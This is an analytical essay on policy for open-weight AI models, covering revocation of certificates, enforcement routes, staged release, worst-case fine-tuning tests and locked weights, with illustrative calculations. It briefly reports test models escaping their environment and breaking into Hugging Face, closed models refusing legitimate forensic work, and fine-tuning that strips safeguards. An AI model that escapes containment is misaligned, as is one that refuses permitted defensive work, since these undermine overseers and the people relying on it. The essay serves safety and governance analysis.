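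The Trump administration has also threatened Chinese developers with sanctions and with the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations subject to export restrictions. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) says a listing would effectively ban US companies from accessing the developer's models without a licence, while ComplexDiscovery says it would mainly restrict what Americans export to the developer. The second account fits the list's usual purpose better, since a company that downloads free weights sends nothing to the developer. Sanctions could prohibit Americans from dealing with the developer, including paying it for a licence, but they would not remove the weights from anyone's server.

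The government's newer AI policy doesn't fill the gap. An executive order President Trump signed in June 2026 set up voluntary government testing of advanced models before release and states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. The testing framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

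### Government agencies and regulated businesses

Governments have the most power over their own computers. The US Department of Homeland Security has ordered civilian agencies to stop buying products from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and to remove the ones they have, as Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports. The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". It doesn't apply to national security systems, and agencies can request exceptions. The order is dated July 24, but the public notice didn't appear until October 20, so some suppliers may have learned of it almost three months late.

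The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that private businesses and individuals in the United States may still use DeepSeek. South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025 because of worries about data collection and leaks. These worries apply mainly to DeepSeek's own app and API, since an agency that runs the published weights on its own servers needn't send the company any data.

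A procurement ban after a revocation could likewise cover third-party products, which is the only way to reach a model inside somebody else's software. The ban would be more useful if it named one model and its derivatives instead of everything one company makes. Suppliers would have to declare which models their products contain. Some wouldn't know, because records of a model's origin often disappear after a few modifications, and others might avoid checking. An agency could address this by making suppliers pay for the replacement if their declaration proved false.

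The power to exclude suppliers is also open to abuse. The DeepSeek order rests on a 2018 law about the security of the government's supply chain. The Department of War used the same law to exclude Anthropic's Claude after the company refused to relax contractual limits on how its customers could use the model, according to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). That exclusion did not follow a failed safety test. Exclusion after a revocation would be easier to trust if the law required the government to cite the certifier's evidence.

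Badly written purchasing rules can also affect far more models than intended. In 2026, the General Services Administration, which does much of the US government's buying, drafted a standard AI clause for its contracts. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that seriously objected to the revised version, and that one objection was that it might exclude open-source AI.

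Regulators can bind private companies through the rules for their industries. Under the EU AI Act, if an organisation has reason to think a high-risk system it uses presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend the system and tell the provider and the authorities. Once this rule applies, a revocation notice would often give a hospital such a reason. But the hospital has this duty only if the danger comes from its own system. Suppose it uses the model to summarise patients' records, and the certificate is revoked because criminals can use other copies for cyberattacks. The hospital would not have to suspend its system on those grounds, because the summaries are no worse than before.

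In the example, deployers are the easiest companies to compel, but stopping them would prevent little of the harm. The main exception is a copy that an intruder could take over, for instance one with access to the hospital's internal network. A regulator could require companies to shut down or isolate such copies within days and give them several months to replace the rest. If the fault instead harmed the model's own users, as dangerous medical advice would, the short deadline should cover everyone who used the model for that purpose.

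A company also has to find its copies of the model. EU rules already require banks and insurers to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. A model that an engineer downloaded for free may not involve such a contract, so it could be missing from the register. Regulators would have to ask for a separate inventory of models.

Insurance has a similar weakness, because the threat of losing cover works only if the company has cover for AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI altogether. A hospital whose policy contains one of these clauses has no generative AI cover to lose by keeping a revoked model. Insurers would have more influence if they covered certified models and excluded the others, but they would first need enough data to set a price.

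### People who modify the model

ComplexDiscovery warns companies in Europe that large-scale fine-tuning could make them providers under the AI Act. They would then have duties of their own, and the European Commission could order them to act. But the threshold is very high. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

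A rough calculation shows how much this leaves out. Training takes about six operations for each weight and each token of data. A model with 100 billion weights and 5 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs

6 × 10^11 × (5 × 10^12) = 3 × 10^24 operations,

and the threshold for a modifier is a third of that, or 10^24. Suppose someone removes the model's safeguards with 50 examples of 1,000 tokens each. That takes 6 × 10^11 × (5 × 10^4) = 3 × 10^16 operations, about 33 million times less than the threshold. Merging and compression may need no training at all. The rule makes sense for finding companies that have in effect built a new model, but it misses nearly everyone who could turn a safe model into a dangerous one.

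The amount of computation used is a poor guide to danger here, so a rule for revoked models would need a different trigger, such as publishing a derivative after receiving notice of the revocation. The publisher would have to name the parent model and either show that the derivative lacks the dangerous ability or take it down. Naming the parent is quick, but a proper test for cyberattack skills may need experts and expensive computing, so most hobbyists would take the model down.

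People who modified the model could fairly complain if their versions were removed along with the original. Someone who improved its Icelandic did nothing wrong, and the fault came from the original developer and the certifier. The regulator could partly address this by testing the most popular derivatives at public expense and letting harmless ones return. It couldn't do much about people who upload modified versions anonymously, as those trying to make a model more dangerous usually will.

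### Banning private possession

The Kaspersky and FCC cases both imposed no restrictions on private users, but a government could make it illegal to keep a revoked model. Possessing sexual images of children is already a crime in most countries, even though the images are as easy to copy as weights. In 2025 the British government introduced a bill that would also make it a crime to possess AI models made or adapted to produce such images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison.

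That offence depends on what someone made or adapted the model to do. The model in the example is general-purpose, its developer had not intended or noticed the ability in question, and most people who downloaded it wanted help with writing or programming. A ban on possession would make them all criminals on the day of the revocation, even those who had not heard about it. Lawmakers would have to allow time for deletion and punish only people who knew that the model was illegal, and that knowledge would be hard to prove.

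The police would also have trouble finding offenders. A model can run at home offline, and its owner can rename the file, encrypt it or keep it on a disk in a drawer. To find it, the police would have to search homes and computers, mostly those of people who had never attacked anyone. Prosecutors would probably use the offence as an extra charge against someone caught for another crime.

A narrower offence could achieve much of this with less intrusion. British law already makes it a crime to obtain a program intending to use it to break into computers. A similar rule for models would cover a ransomware gang but not a hobbyist, and it would apply whether or not a certifier had revoked the model's certification. This comes close to the Atlantic Council's slogan for open models, "Regulate conduct, not code". But it would help only if the police learned of someone's intentions before the attack,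 so it would prevent fewer attacks than a ban that people obeyed.

### Would a ban stop only the law-abiding?

A ban on open-weight models became a subject of public debate in the United States in 2026, after Kimi K3 came close to the best American models. *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma, 2026), a Lawfare analysis, starts from the questions of what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The AI reporter Tony Peng, quoted by MacCarthy, thinks nobody could, because published weights spread around the world in minutes. He argues that a US ban would stop legitimate American companies and researchers from using the weights, while "bad actors abroad would simply download them".

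MacCarthy replies that criminals need to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run the model on machines owned by a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that all of these companies are subject to US law. He compares Peng's argument to the saying that if governments outlaw guns, only outlaws will have guns. Governments ban guns anyway, and he thinks this makes the public safer. A ban on dangerous models would likewise push them underground, where ordinary companies and users would rarely go.

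The comparison with guns makes his case look stronger than it is, because a gun is hard to make and can be in only one place, whereas one surviving copy of a model can supply everyone. He also leaves out BitTorrent and people who run models on their own hardware. His comparison with images of child abuse is closer, because those are also files. Bans and hash matching have made such images much harder to come across on ordinary websites, but have not stopped determined people from sharing them.

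Peng's argument also has a gap, because it considers only legitimate users and bad actors who can get whatever they want. Casual misusers may well give up once the model is missing from Hugging Face and every commercial service. But a ban would do much less to stop the skilled attackers who cause the most damage with a model like the one in the running example, so Peng's argument is probably more accurate for that model than for open-weight models in general.

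Much of the industry has publicly supported open weights. On July 24, 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations published a letter asking the US government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". ComplexDiscovery counted 77 signatories a few days later, and Dries Buytaert has since put the number above 230. The signatories argue that relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure, while open weights let many more people find a model's faults and develop safeguards (Microsoft, 2026). Two days before the letter was published, nearly 200 start-ups wrote to the president to oppose a ban on Chinese models, saying it would raise their costs.

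Nearly everyone involved has money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips on which people run downloaded models, and Meta publishes models of its own. Anthropic, which did not sign the letter, sells access to hosted models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the company had never advocated a ban and considered open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He called for safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

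The two sides disagree less about revocation than their tone suggests. The letter opposes broad or premature restrictions, and Amodei's praise excludes models with dangerous capabilities. MacCarthy himself calls a general ban on open models "a terrible idea", and MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, wants Chinese models to face the same mandatory testing as any others. All of these positions are compatible with banning a single model after a serious danger has been demonstrated. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, observes that the American fight is less about what AI can do than about who may build, copy and distribute it. A certifier's evidence would at least return the discussion to what a particular model can do.

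Even a narrow ban can hinder people who defend against cyberattacks. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to ComplexDiscovery, the best closed American models refused to process the evidence because they couldn't tell that Hugging Face was the defender, so the company used a Chinese open-source model instead. A model that is good at attacking computers is often good at investigating attacks, so a complete ban on the model in the example would deprive some defenders of a useful tool. The law could let approved security teams keep it, much as the DeepSeek order lets agencies ask for exceptions.

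Some other objections apply only to broader bans. Brookings argues that banning Chinese open-weight models would weaken American companies' incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. It cites US tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices. Other governments would have less reason to retaliate against a rule that applied equally to American models with the same abilities.

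### Hosts and users abroad

A US order to Hugging Face doesn't bind ModelScope, the Chinese platform run by Alibaba, so Americans could still get the model there. They could also buy access over the internet from a Chinese inference provider. A government could order internet providers to block such sites, but people can get around this with a virtual private network, a service that makes their connection appear to come from another country. MacCarthy accepts that offshore companies and customers are the real problem for enforcement. He proposes that the US cooperate with China on narrow, technical dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, using access to the US market as leverage.

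China might be willing to restrict some releases for its own reasons. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe an emerging policy under which developers could release basic models freely, frontier models would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside the country. They also think Beijing supports open weights partly to exploit "the absence of any U.S. legal tools for regulating published weights". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that observers have predicted a more closed Chinese system since January 2025, but open releases have continued. A review before release would not address a model whose danger became apparent six months later. A Chinese regulator would then have to act on evidence from a foreign certifier or repeat the tests itself.

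Countries that have built services on a model may also hesitate to ban it. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, sums up China's strategy as "Give the weights away, sell the stack around it, own the dependency." A government whose hospitals and ministries use the model would have to pay to replace it, perhaps because a certifier in a rival country revoked its certification. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standards for when developers should release advanced models openly, so governments don't yet have an agreed way to judge when a model is too dangerous.

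Partial agreement would still help. If the United States, the EU and a few others recognised each other's revocations, the companies that run most Western cloud services and host most models would follow a single list. Customers could still move to services elsewhere, but businesses with sensitive data would often be reluctant to.

### How much use would stop

It is possible to estimate what all these duties would achieve together by treating each way of using the model separately. Call a route's share of the activity *s*, and call *c* the share of activity on that route that stops after the revocation, or its compliance. Revocation effectiveness, *e*, is then the sum over all the routes:

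*e* = *s*₁*c*₁ + *s*₂*c*₂ + *s*₃*c*₃

The figures below are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Route | Share of ordinary use | Share of misuse | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference providers | 50% | 10% | 95% |
| Company servers | 30% | 20% | 70% |
| Private copies | 20% | 70% | 5% |
| Total that stops | about 70% | 27% | |

For ordinary use, the sum is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.695, so revocation stops about 70% of it. For misuse, the sum is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.27, so revocation stops only 27%, even though compliance on each route is the same. Counting users would therefore make the revocation look successful when it fails to stop most attacks. The misuse figure matters more in this example because the harm comes from attacks.

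Even 27% may be too high. The table assumes that everyone on a route complies at the same rate, but a criminal who rents a server is less likely to comply than a hospital. If compliance among misusers on company servers were 20% instead of 70%, *e* would fall to 17%. Some attackers who lose access through one route will also find another, or switch to a different model. If half of the misuse that stopped in the original example started again elsewhere, *e* would fall from 27% to 13.5%. The calculation also treats every misuse as equally harmful, although the skilled groups that are hardest to stop probably do more damage.

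The figures also suggest where extra enforcement would help. Raising inference providers' compliance from 95% to 100% would add only half a percentage point to the share of misuse stopped. Raising compliance on company servers from 70% to 90% would add four points. Raising it for private copies from 5% to 15% would add seven, but would require the most intrusive measures. Changing each route's share of misuse might be more practical than changing its compliance rate. If a model were so large that private copies accounted for only 20% of misuse, with 40% on each of the other routes, *e* would be 67% at the original compliance rates. That estimate is optimistic about criminals who rent servers, but it shows why any estimate of how well revocation will work should include the amount of hardware a model needs.

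A regulator could measure some of these numbers. Inference providers can count the requests they handle for each model, and inspectors can check how many providers have stopped serving a decertified one. Compliance on company servers is harder to measure, but surveys and inventories would give a rough figure. Government agencies could report their own compliance exactly if they knew which models they were running. There is very little data on private copies. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research, points out that no central source fully tracks how open models spread, because people can run them on any suitable machine. Download and derivative counts are available, but they don't show how many people still use a model.

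The result depends most on how misuse divides between the routes, which nobody knows. Investigators could collect figures from solved attacks, but these would be biased. An attacker who uses an inference provider leaves records with that company, while one who uses a private copy may leave no trace of the model. The figures would therefore overstate the share of misuse on the routes that are easiest to control, and make revocation look more effective than it is.

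## Testing and staged release before weights become public

If revoking a model's certificate would prevent only a small part of the harm, its developer needs stronger evidence of safety before publishing the weights. A simple calculation gives an idea of how much stronger. Let *B* be the benefit of releasing the model and *q* the chance that it has a danger nobody has noticed. *H*₁ is the harm such a danger causes before its discovery, and *H*₂ is the harm it would cause afterwards if nobody did anything. Revocation prevents a share *e* of the later harm, so

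expected loss = *q* × (*H*₁ + (1 − *e*) × *H*₂)

Suppose that, in millions of euros, *B* is 10, *H*₁ is 20 and *H*₂ is 180, and that *q* is 10%. The later harm is larger because copies last for years, while the discovery takes only months. A developer that hosts the model might prevent 95% of the later harm by switching it off. The expected loss is then 0.1 × (20 + 0.05 × 180) = 2.9, so releasing the model is worth 10 − 2.9 = 7.1. If the developer instead publishes the weights of the same model, with the same hidden danger, and *e* is 0.27, as in the invented figures for misuse through different routes, the expected loss is 0.1 × (20 + 0.73 × 180) = 15.1, and publication is worth −5.1.

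With these numbers, publication breaks even only if revocation prevents about 56% of the later harm. A developer that can't achieve this has to reduce *q*, the chance of a hidden danger, instead. The hosted model is worth releasing if *q* is below about 34%, but the open-weight model is worth releasing only if *q* is below 6.6%, about a fifth of that.

### What a trial is worth

A developer can learn more about a model by running it as a hosted service for a while before publishing the weights. Suppose this trial costs 1 and finds a hidden danger 60% of the time, in which case the developer never publishes. Nine times out of ten there is no danger and the developer gets the full benefit. The trial misses a real danger with a probability of 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, and the benefit of 10 then comes with harm of 151.4. Staged release is therefore worth

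0.9 × 10 + 0.04 × (10 − 151.4) − 1 = 2.3

| | Hosted (*e* = 0.95) | Open weights (*e* = 0.27) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from immediate release | 2.9 | 15.1 |
| Value of immediate release | +7.1 | −5.1 |
| Value of release after one trial | +7.2 | +2.3 |

The trial adds 7.5 to the value of publishing the weights but only 0.1 to the value of a hosted release, because a developer who hosts the model can correct most problems later.

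Waiting longer can also be worthwhile. If a second trial also cost 1 and found 60% of the dangers that the first had missed, staged publication would be worth 4.8. A third trial would raise this to 5.2, but a fourth would lower it to 4.9 because few dangers would be left to find. In practice, later trials would probably find a smaller share of the remaining dangers, since testers who use the same methods tend to miss the same things.

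The calculation ignores harm during the trial and assumes that the trial never stops a safe model. (If it stopped 5% of them, staged publication would be worth about 1.9.) It treats a hosted model and an open one as equally harmful before discovery, although a host may notice misuse sooner. It also counts a model that fails the trial as worthless, although the developer might be able to repair it or keep it as a restricted service. Nobody knows the values of *q* or *H*₂ for any real model, so the numbers are useful mainly for comparing policies.

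Openness may also raise the benefit, *B*, because people can study the weights, adapt them to neglected languages, use them on private data and rely on them not to change. *B* would have to be about 15 instead of 10 for staged publication to be worth as much as keeping the model hosted. That is plausible for many models, but a developer should have to argue for it.

### Staged release since GPT-2

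In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a much smaller version because it worried about fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Each stage was an open release, so OpenAI could observe what people did with a weaker model before giving them a stronger one. But two recent computer science graduates had already published a replica of the full model in August. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, and critics have cited it ever since as a case of exaggerated caution.

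Release stages now differ more often in the kind of access than in model size. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Vetted security partners first evaluated it in controlled settings, then more people got access through Z.ai's own services, and then Z.ai published the weights. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, says that Z.ai added two weeks of safety evaluation before publishing the weights because of the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities. The licence requires a security review before any organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion offers the model as a service.

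Two weeks is a short trial. Z.ai already knew that GLM-5.3 was unusually capable, since its launch announcement put the model level with Anthropic's Mythos 5 at reviewing code and finding vulnerabilities. 杨 (2026) reported in *智谱发布 GLM-5.3* that the remaining work was meant to limit the model's potential for attacks while keeping its value for defence. The work doesn't seem to have limited that potential much, because Anthropic's testers later got past the published model's safeguards in most of their simulated tests. Even a two-month trial might have missed the attack on Firefox, which researchers demonstrated nine weeks after publication.

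Z.ai also announced on the first day that the weights would follow within two weeks. A developer that has publicly promised a date will find it awkward to withhold them, whatever the evaluation shows. A certifier could avoid this by barring developers from announcing a publication date until the trial ends.

Thinking Machines, an American company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, set out a more general approach in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026). It proposed widening access in steps, choosing "the most open option the evidence supports" at each one. Defenders would get access first so they could repair their systems. Some would then be allowed to fine-tune the model on the developer's computers, and vetted safety researchers could examine the weights. The public would get a monitored service before anyone could download the model. The company would not automatically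 publish the weights after these steps, but it expects some models it holds back to become safer to publish as defences improve.

Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in this plan because it sells hosted fine-tuning, one of the stages it recommends. Hosted fine-tuning keeps the weights under the provider's control, but it creates more risk than only letting users query the model.

Thinking Machines used a shorter process for its first model, Inkling. Four outside organisations tested the model before release. It doesn't seem to have had a stage of monitored public access, since Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported at the launch that the full weights were already on Hugging Face. The weights of a smaller version were to follow after testing. Thinking Machines justified publication by arguing that people could already download models at least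 as capable in dangerous areas. It has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, or what should stop a release. A certifier would need answers to both questions, because without them a developer could describe almost any release as staged.

### Green, yellow and red models

The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 comes closer to such rules. They ask developers to consider where people will use a model, who might misuse it, what it would enable them to do, and how well society could withstand the result. For open weights, they say developers should judge a model by what a well-resourced group could get out of it with further training, not by how it behaves as published. Developers should also set a lower limit on dangerous abilities than they would for a hosted model, because publication gives every kind of user access at once.

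The result places the model in one of three zones. A developer may publish a green model in full, provided the risk would stay acceptable even if somebody removed the safeguards. If a model is yellow, the developer restricts or stages the release, for example by giving vetted researchers access or by hosting the model while considering whether to publish the weights. If a model is red, the developer suspends the release until it has evaluated the model again.

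The running example is a green or yellow model that turns out to be red after publication. Since nobody can reverse the release, the framework says that "mitigation must shift to ecosystem-level responses". Elsewhere it mentions responses including identity checks and monitoring by download platforms, ways to trace derivatives, and shared warnings about incidents. But it includes no equivalent of a recall, although Z.ai, which helped to write it, had good reason to include one if it knew of any that worked.

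These responses depend on hosts and users who had no part in the decision to publish. Before certifying a yellow model, a certifier could ask for a plan covering how the developer would contact businesses, which hosts had agreed to act on a warning, and who would pay for a replacement. The certifier has far more influence before publication, when it can still refuse the certificate, than six months later.

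The framework sets no numerical limits, so two developers could place the same model in different zones. Özcan and colleagues similarly propose tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety and the context of use. Both schemes depend heavily on how well tests measure what a model could do if misused.

### Testing what others could make of a model

Testing only the file that a developer plans to publish would miss much of the danger, because people can change it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested for this before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it, then measured how dangerous it had become. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but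 without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

The researchers first produced a version that almost never refused harmful requests. They then trained versions to be better at biology or at hacking, and gave them tools such as a web browser. They compared these versions with other models, including o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be below "High", its threshold for dangerous ability. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives beginners real help in creating known biological threats.

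Training improved the model's biology scores considerably. The trained model beat o3 by one point on a test of practical knowledge that experts seldom write down, but scored lower than o3 on the other internal biology tests. On outside tests by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

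The hacking version improved much less. The researchers trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions, but its gain on professional-level puzzles was small enough to be due to chance. In simulated computer networks, every model they tested failed completely without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but would risk detection on a live system.

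OpenAI's internal safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either area, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). This conclusion helped the company decide to publish. In at least one area, however, the margin was not large. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that on one biology test the best models, open and closed, scored within five percentage points of estimated expert performance.

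A test like this gives much better evidence than counting how often the published model refuses, but it shows only what one team achieved at one time. The researchers acknowledge that their tools were fairly simple and their training data was limited. For instance, they had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Someone with better methods might achieve more with the same weights a year later.

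GLM-5.3 shows how large such a gain can be. Z.ai started from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes all the improvement to further training. On one test of command-line work, the score rose from 4.6 to 28.3. In principle, an outsider with enough money and skill could train GLM-5.2's published weights in a similar way. A certificate for GLM-5.2 that relied on a modest attempt to improve it might therefore have been badly wrong.

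The certificate in the running example should therefore rest on tests of the published file, a version whose refusals have been removed, and versions with specialised training and good tools. It should state how much the testers spent and when. It should have an expiry date, because testers who failed to produce a dangerous version in 2026 might succeed with the same budget in 2027. The certifier should run or supervise the most important tests, since OpenAI largely tested its own product.

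*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four criteria for evaluations designed around the particular risks of open weights. It reviews 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four criteria, and most met none.

It would be wasteful to test every open-weight model as thoroughly as gpt-oss. Under EU law, a regulator should not demand a burdensome evaluation if a less burdensome one would be equally effective. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) argues that applying this principle requires research that mostly hasn't been done, and asks evaluation designers to record how informative and how burdensome each evaluation is. Tse and colleagues suggest basing the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model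 that surpassed them would need an outside audit and the most intensive testing, while one far behind would need only simple checks.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that tests involving further training are especially expensive, so certifiers couldn't test every derivative this way. A certifier could instead test a few versions before publication to see which kinds of change matter most, then require a new certificate when a business makes one of those changes.

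### Removing a danger before release

Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't remove the knowledge it would need to answer them, so such safeguards are easy to undo. A developer could instead avoid teaching the model that knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), using models with 6.9 billion weights, which are small by current standards. The team came mainly from AISI and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group.

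Researchers removed documents related to biological threats from the training data, then trained models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A program searched for suspicious terms, which appeared in about 8% of documents. The stricter version of the filter discarded all of these documents. The milder version used a small AI classifier on part of the data to keep the harmless ones. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

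The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics, and the researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. They resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless text did not weaken the protection, so a company adapting the model for its own use would be less likely to remove that protection by accident.

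O'Brien and colleagues caution that they measured biological knowledge with multiple-choice questions, which are only a rough substitute for measuring the ability to cause harm. Choosing the longest answer was right 46% of the time on the original set of questions, so they removed many that a model could guess. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it with the question, and none of the defences they tested withstood every attack. Ten thousand steps is also not much for a determined group. The researchers think good training material may be the greater obstacle, since the dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to create.

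Filtering training data probably has to be thorough to work. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data used to train gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model was about as good at biology as one would expect without this reduction.

Filtering training data also seems better suited to removing dangerous biological knowledge than skill at cyberattacks. Much of that knowledge consists of specific facts found in a few documents. Skill at cyberattacks depends more on general programming ability and practice, which a developer can't remove without making the model worse at ordinary software work. GLM-5.3 gained its skills from exercises at a later stage of training than the one at which O'Brien's team filtered data. A developer could leave out exercises in attacking software, but an attacker might add them later.

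Another approach is to confine a dangerous ability to a separate part of the model during training and withhold that part at publication. Tse and colleagues report that researchers have so far shown this only on a small scale. If either approach worked for a particular danger, it would reduce the harm from every copy, including those regulators cannot find. A certifier should therefore give more credit to a model that lacks a dangerous ability than to one that has it but refuses to use it.

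### Weights that need a key

A developer could also publish weights that people can download but not run without permission. The developer would encrypt the file, and a key server would release the key only to an approved chip, which would decrypt the weights without exposing them to the user. If a certifier revoked the model's certificate, the server would stop issuing keys. Approved chips would have to request a new key regularly, say once a week, because otherwise a machine that already had one could keep running the model indefinitely.

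This would make revocation something like the expiry of a website's certificate, and *e* could be almost as high as for a hosted model. But a single person could extract the weights and publish an ordinary copy. Suppose the chance of this is 20%, and that it would lower *e* from 0.95 to 0.27. The average *e* is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.27 = 0.81. With the earlier numbers, release is worth about +4.7, but only +1.0 if the chance of extraction is 50%.

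Those estimates assume that locking the weights doesn't reduce the benefit, but it would. The model would no longer run on an ordinary laptop or stay available if the key server closed. Users might be unable to modify it freely, and the server's operator would learn who was running it and when. The model would not be open-weight by the usual definition. It would be closer to a hosted model running in the customer's building. Hospitals and banks might accept this, since they could still keep their data on their own machines.

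The technology for locking models isn't ready either. Tse and colleagues call encryption and hardware-held keys promising, but note that nobody has demonstrated them on a frontier model. Experience with other digital locks is discouraging. In 1999, about three years after the first DVDs went on sale, programmers published software that removed the discs' copy protection, and film companies could not fix the discs they had already sold. A locked model would be an equally attractive target.

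A simpler restriction is to let only approved people download the weights. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests that developers may in future offer some models' weights only to verified users. A verified user could still pass them on. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights publicly. Restricted downloads can give researchers access during a trial, but a developer should treat even a restricted release as possibly irreversible.

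### What delay costs

A trial delays access for people who could use the model to protect themselves. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found more than 2,400 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including one in code written four decades ago, according to ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026). While defenders wait for such a tool, flaws they could have fixed stay open, and criminals may find them by other means.

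But Z.ai announced this figure two weeks before it published the weights. The flaws came to light while it still controlled the model, so defenders can get much of the benefit during a hosted trial. They would lose the most if they needed to run the model on confidential systems or if the hosted version refused legitimate security work, as closed models did during the attack on Hugging Face. Developers could reduce this loss by approving security teams in advance and giving them a version that refuses fewer requests.

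Safety researchers have a similar complaint. Thinking Machines points out that researchers learned how shallow refusals are only because they could examine open weights directly. Vetted access would let some of this work continue, but it favours people at well-known institutions, and a student with a good idea might never be approved. Other developers lose time too, since many build on open models. Thinking Machines, for example, trained Inkling partly on data from China's Kimi K2.5.

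In the calculation, the trial reduced the benefit by a tenth. If a model is useful for about a year before better ones replace it, that is roughly five weeks in which nobody can use it, or longer if a hosted version is available. Staged publication would remain worthwhile until the trial reduced the benefit by about 3.3, or a third. A six-month trial with no access at all would reduce it by about 5, which is too much unless the trial found a much larger share of dangers. This is a reason to put more testers on a short trial instead of waiting for problems to appear.

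### If others would release it anyway

Developers often argue that caution achieves nothing because a rival will soon publish an equally capable model. The replication of GPT-2 supports this argument, as does the small gap in capability between the best open and closed models today. The US version of the argument is that strict rules at home would let China take the lead. Brookings warns that rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems in the United States and give other countries the lead in open ones.

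This is a good argument against long national bans, but a weaker one against short trials. Z.ai, one of the rivals that worry American companies, held back its own weights for two weeks. A rival's model also may not have the same hidden danger. If the danger comes from an unusual choice in training, one developer's delay could prevent it completely.

A related argument is that regulators should count only marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what people could already do with existing models and tools. If 80% of the attacks in the example would happen anyway because criminals can use another model, the expected loss falls from 15.1 to 3.0, and immediate publication becomes worth +7.0. Tse and colleagues accept this reasoning and consider the added risk minimal when a model only offers abilities that people can already get cheaply and easily.

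But existing models can replace the benefits too. If businesses could also get 80% of the benefit elsewhere, the benefit of publication falls to 2 and its value is −1.0. A developer that discounts the harm because of rival models should discount the benefit for the same reason. The two discounts needn't be equal, because a criminal may need only one suitable model, while each additional open model can still lower prices or work better in a particular language.

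Judging releases only by marginal risk can also let danger build up when many developers do it. If each new model is 10% more dangerous than the last, no single release seems to matter, but after ten releases the danger is 2.6 times as great. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. In their own comparison, they gave their model, gpt-oss, extra training but tested the other open models without it, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its competitors than it was.

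The most sensible rule for a certificate would be to judge a model by its marginal risk only if its absolute risk is below a fixed ceiling. A developer could publish a model that adds little risk beyond what is already available, unless it has an ability too dangerous for any public model to have. This rule can't settle the running example in advance, because testers can't compare an ability they haven't found. They could at least check whether similar models have shown unexpected abilities, and test for those first.

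### The exemption in the US review

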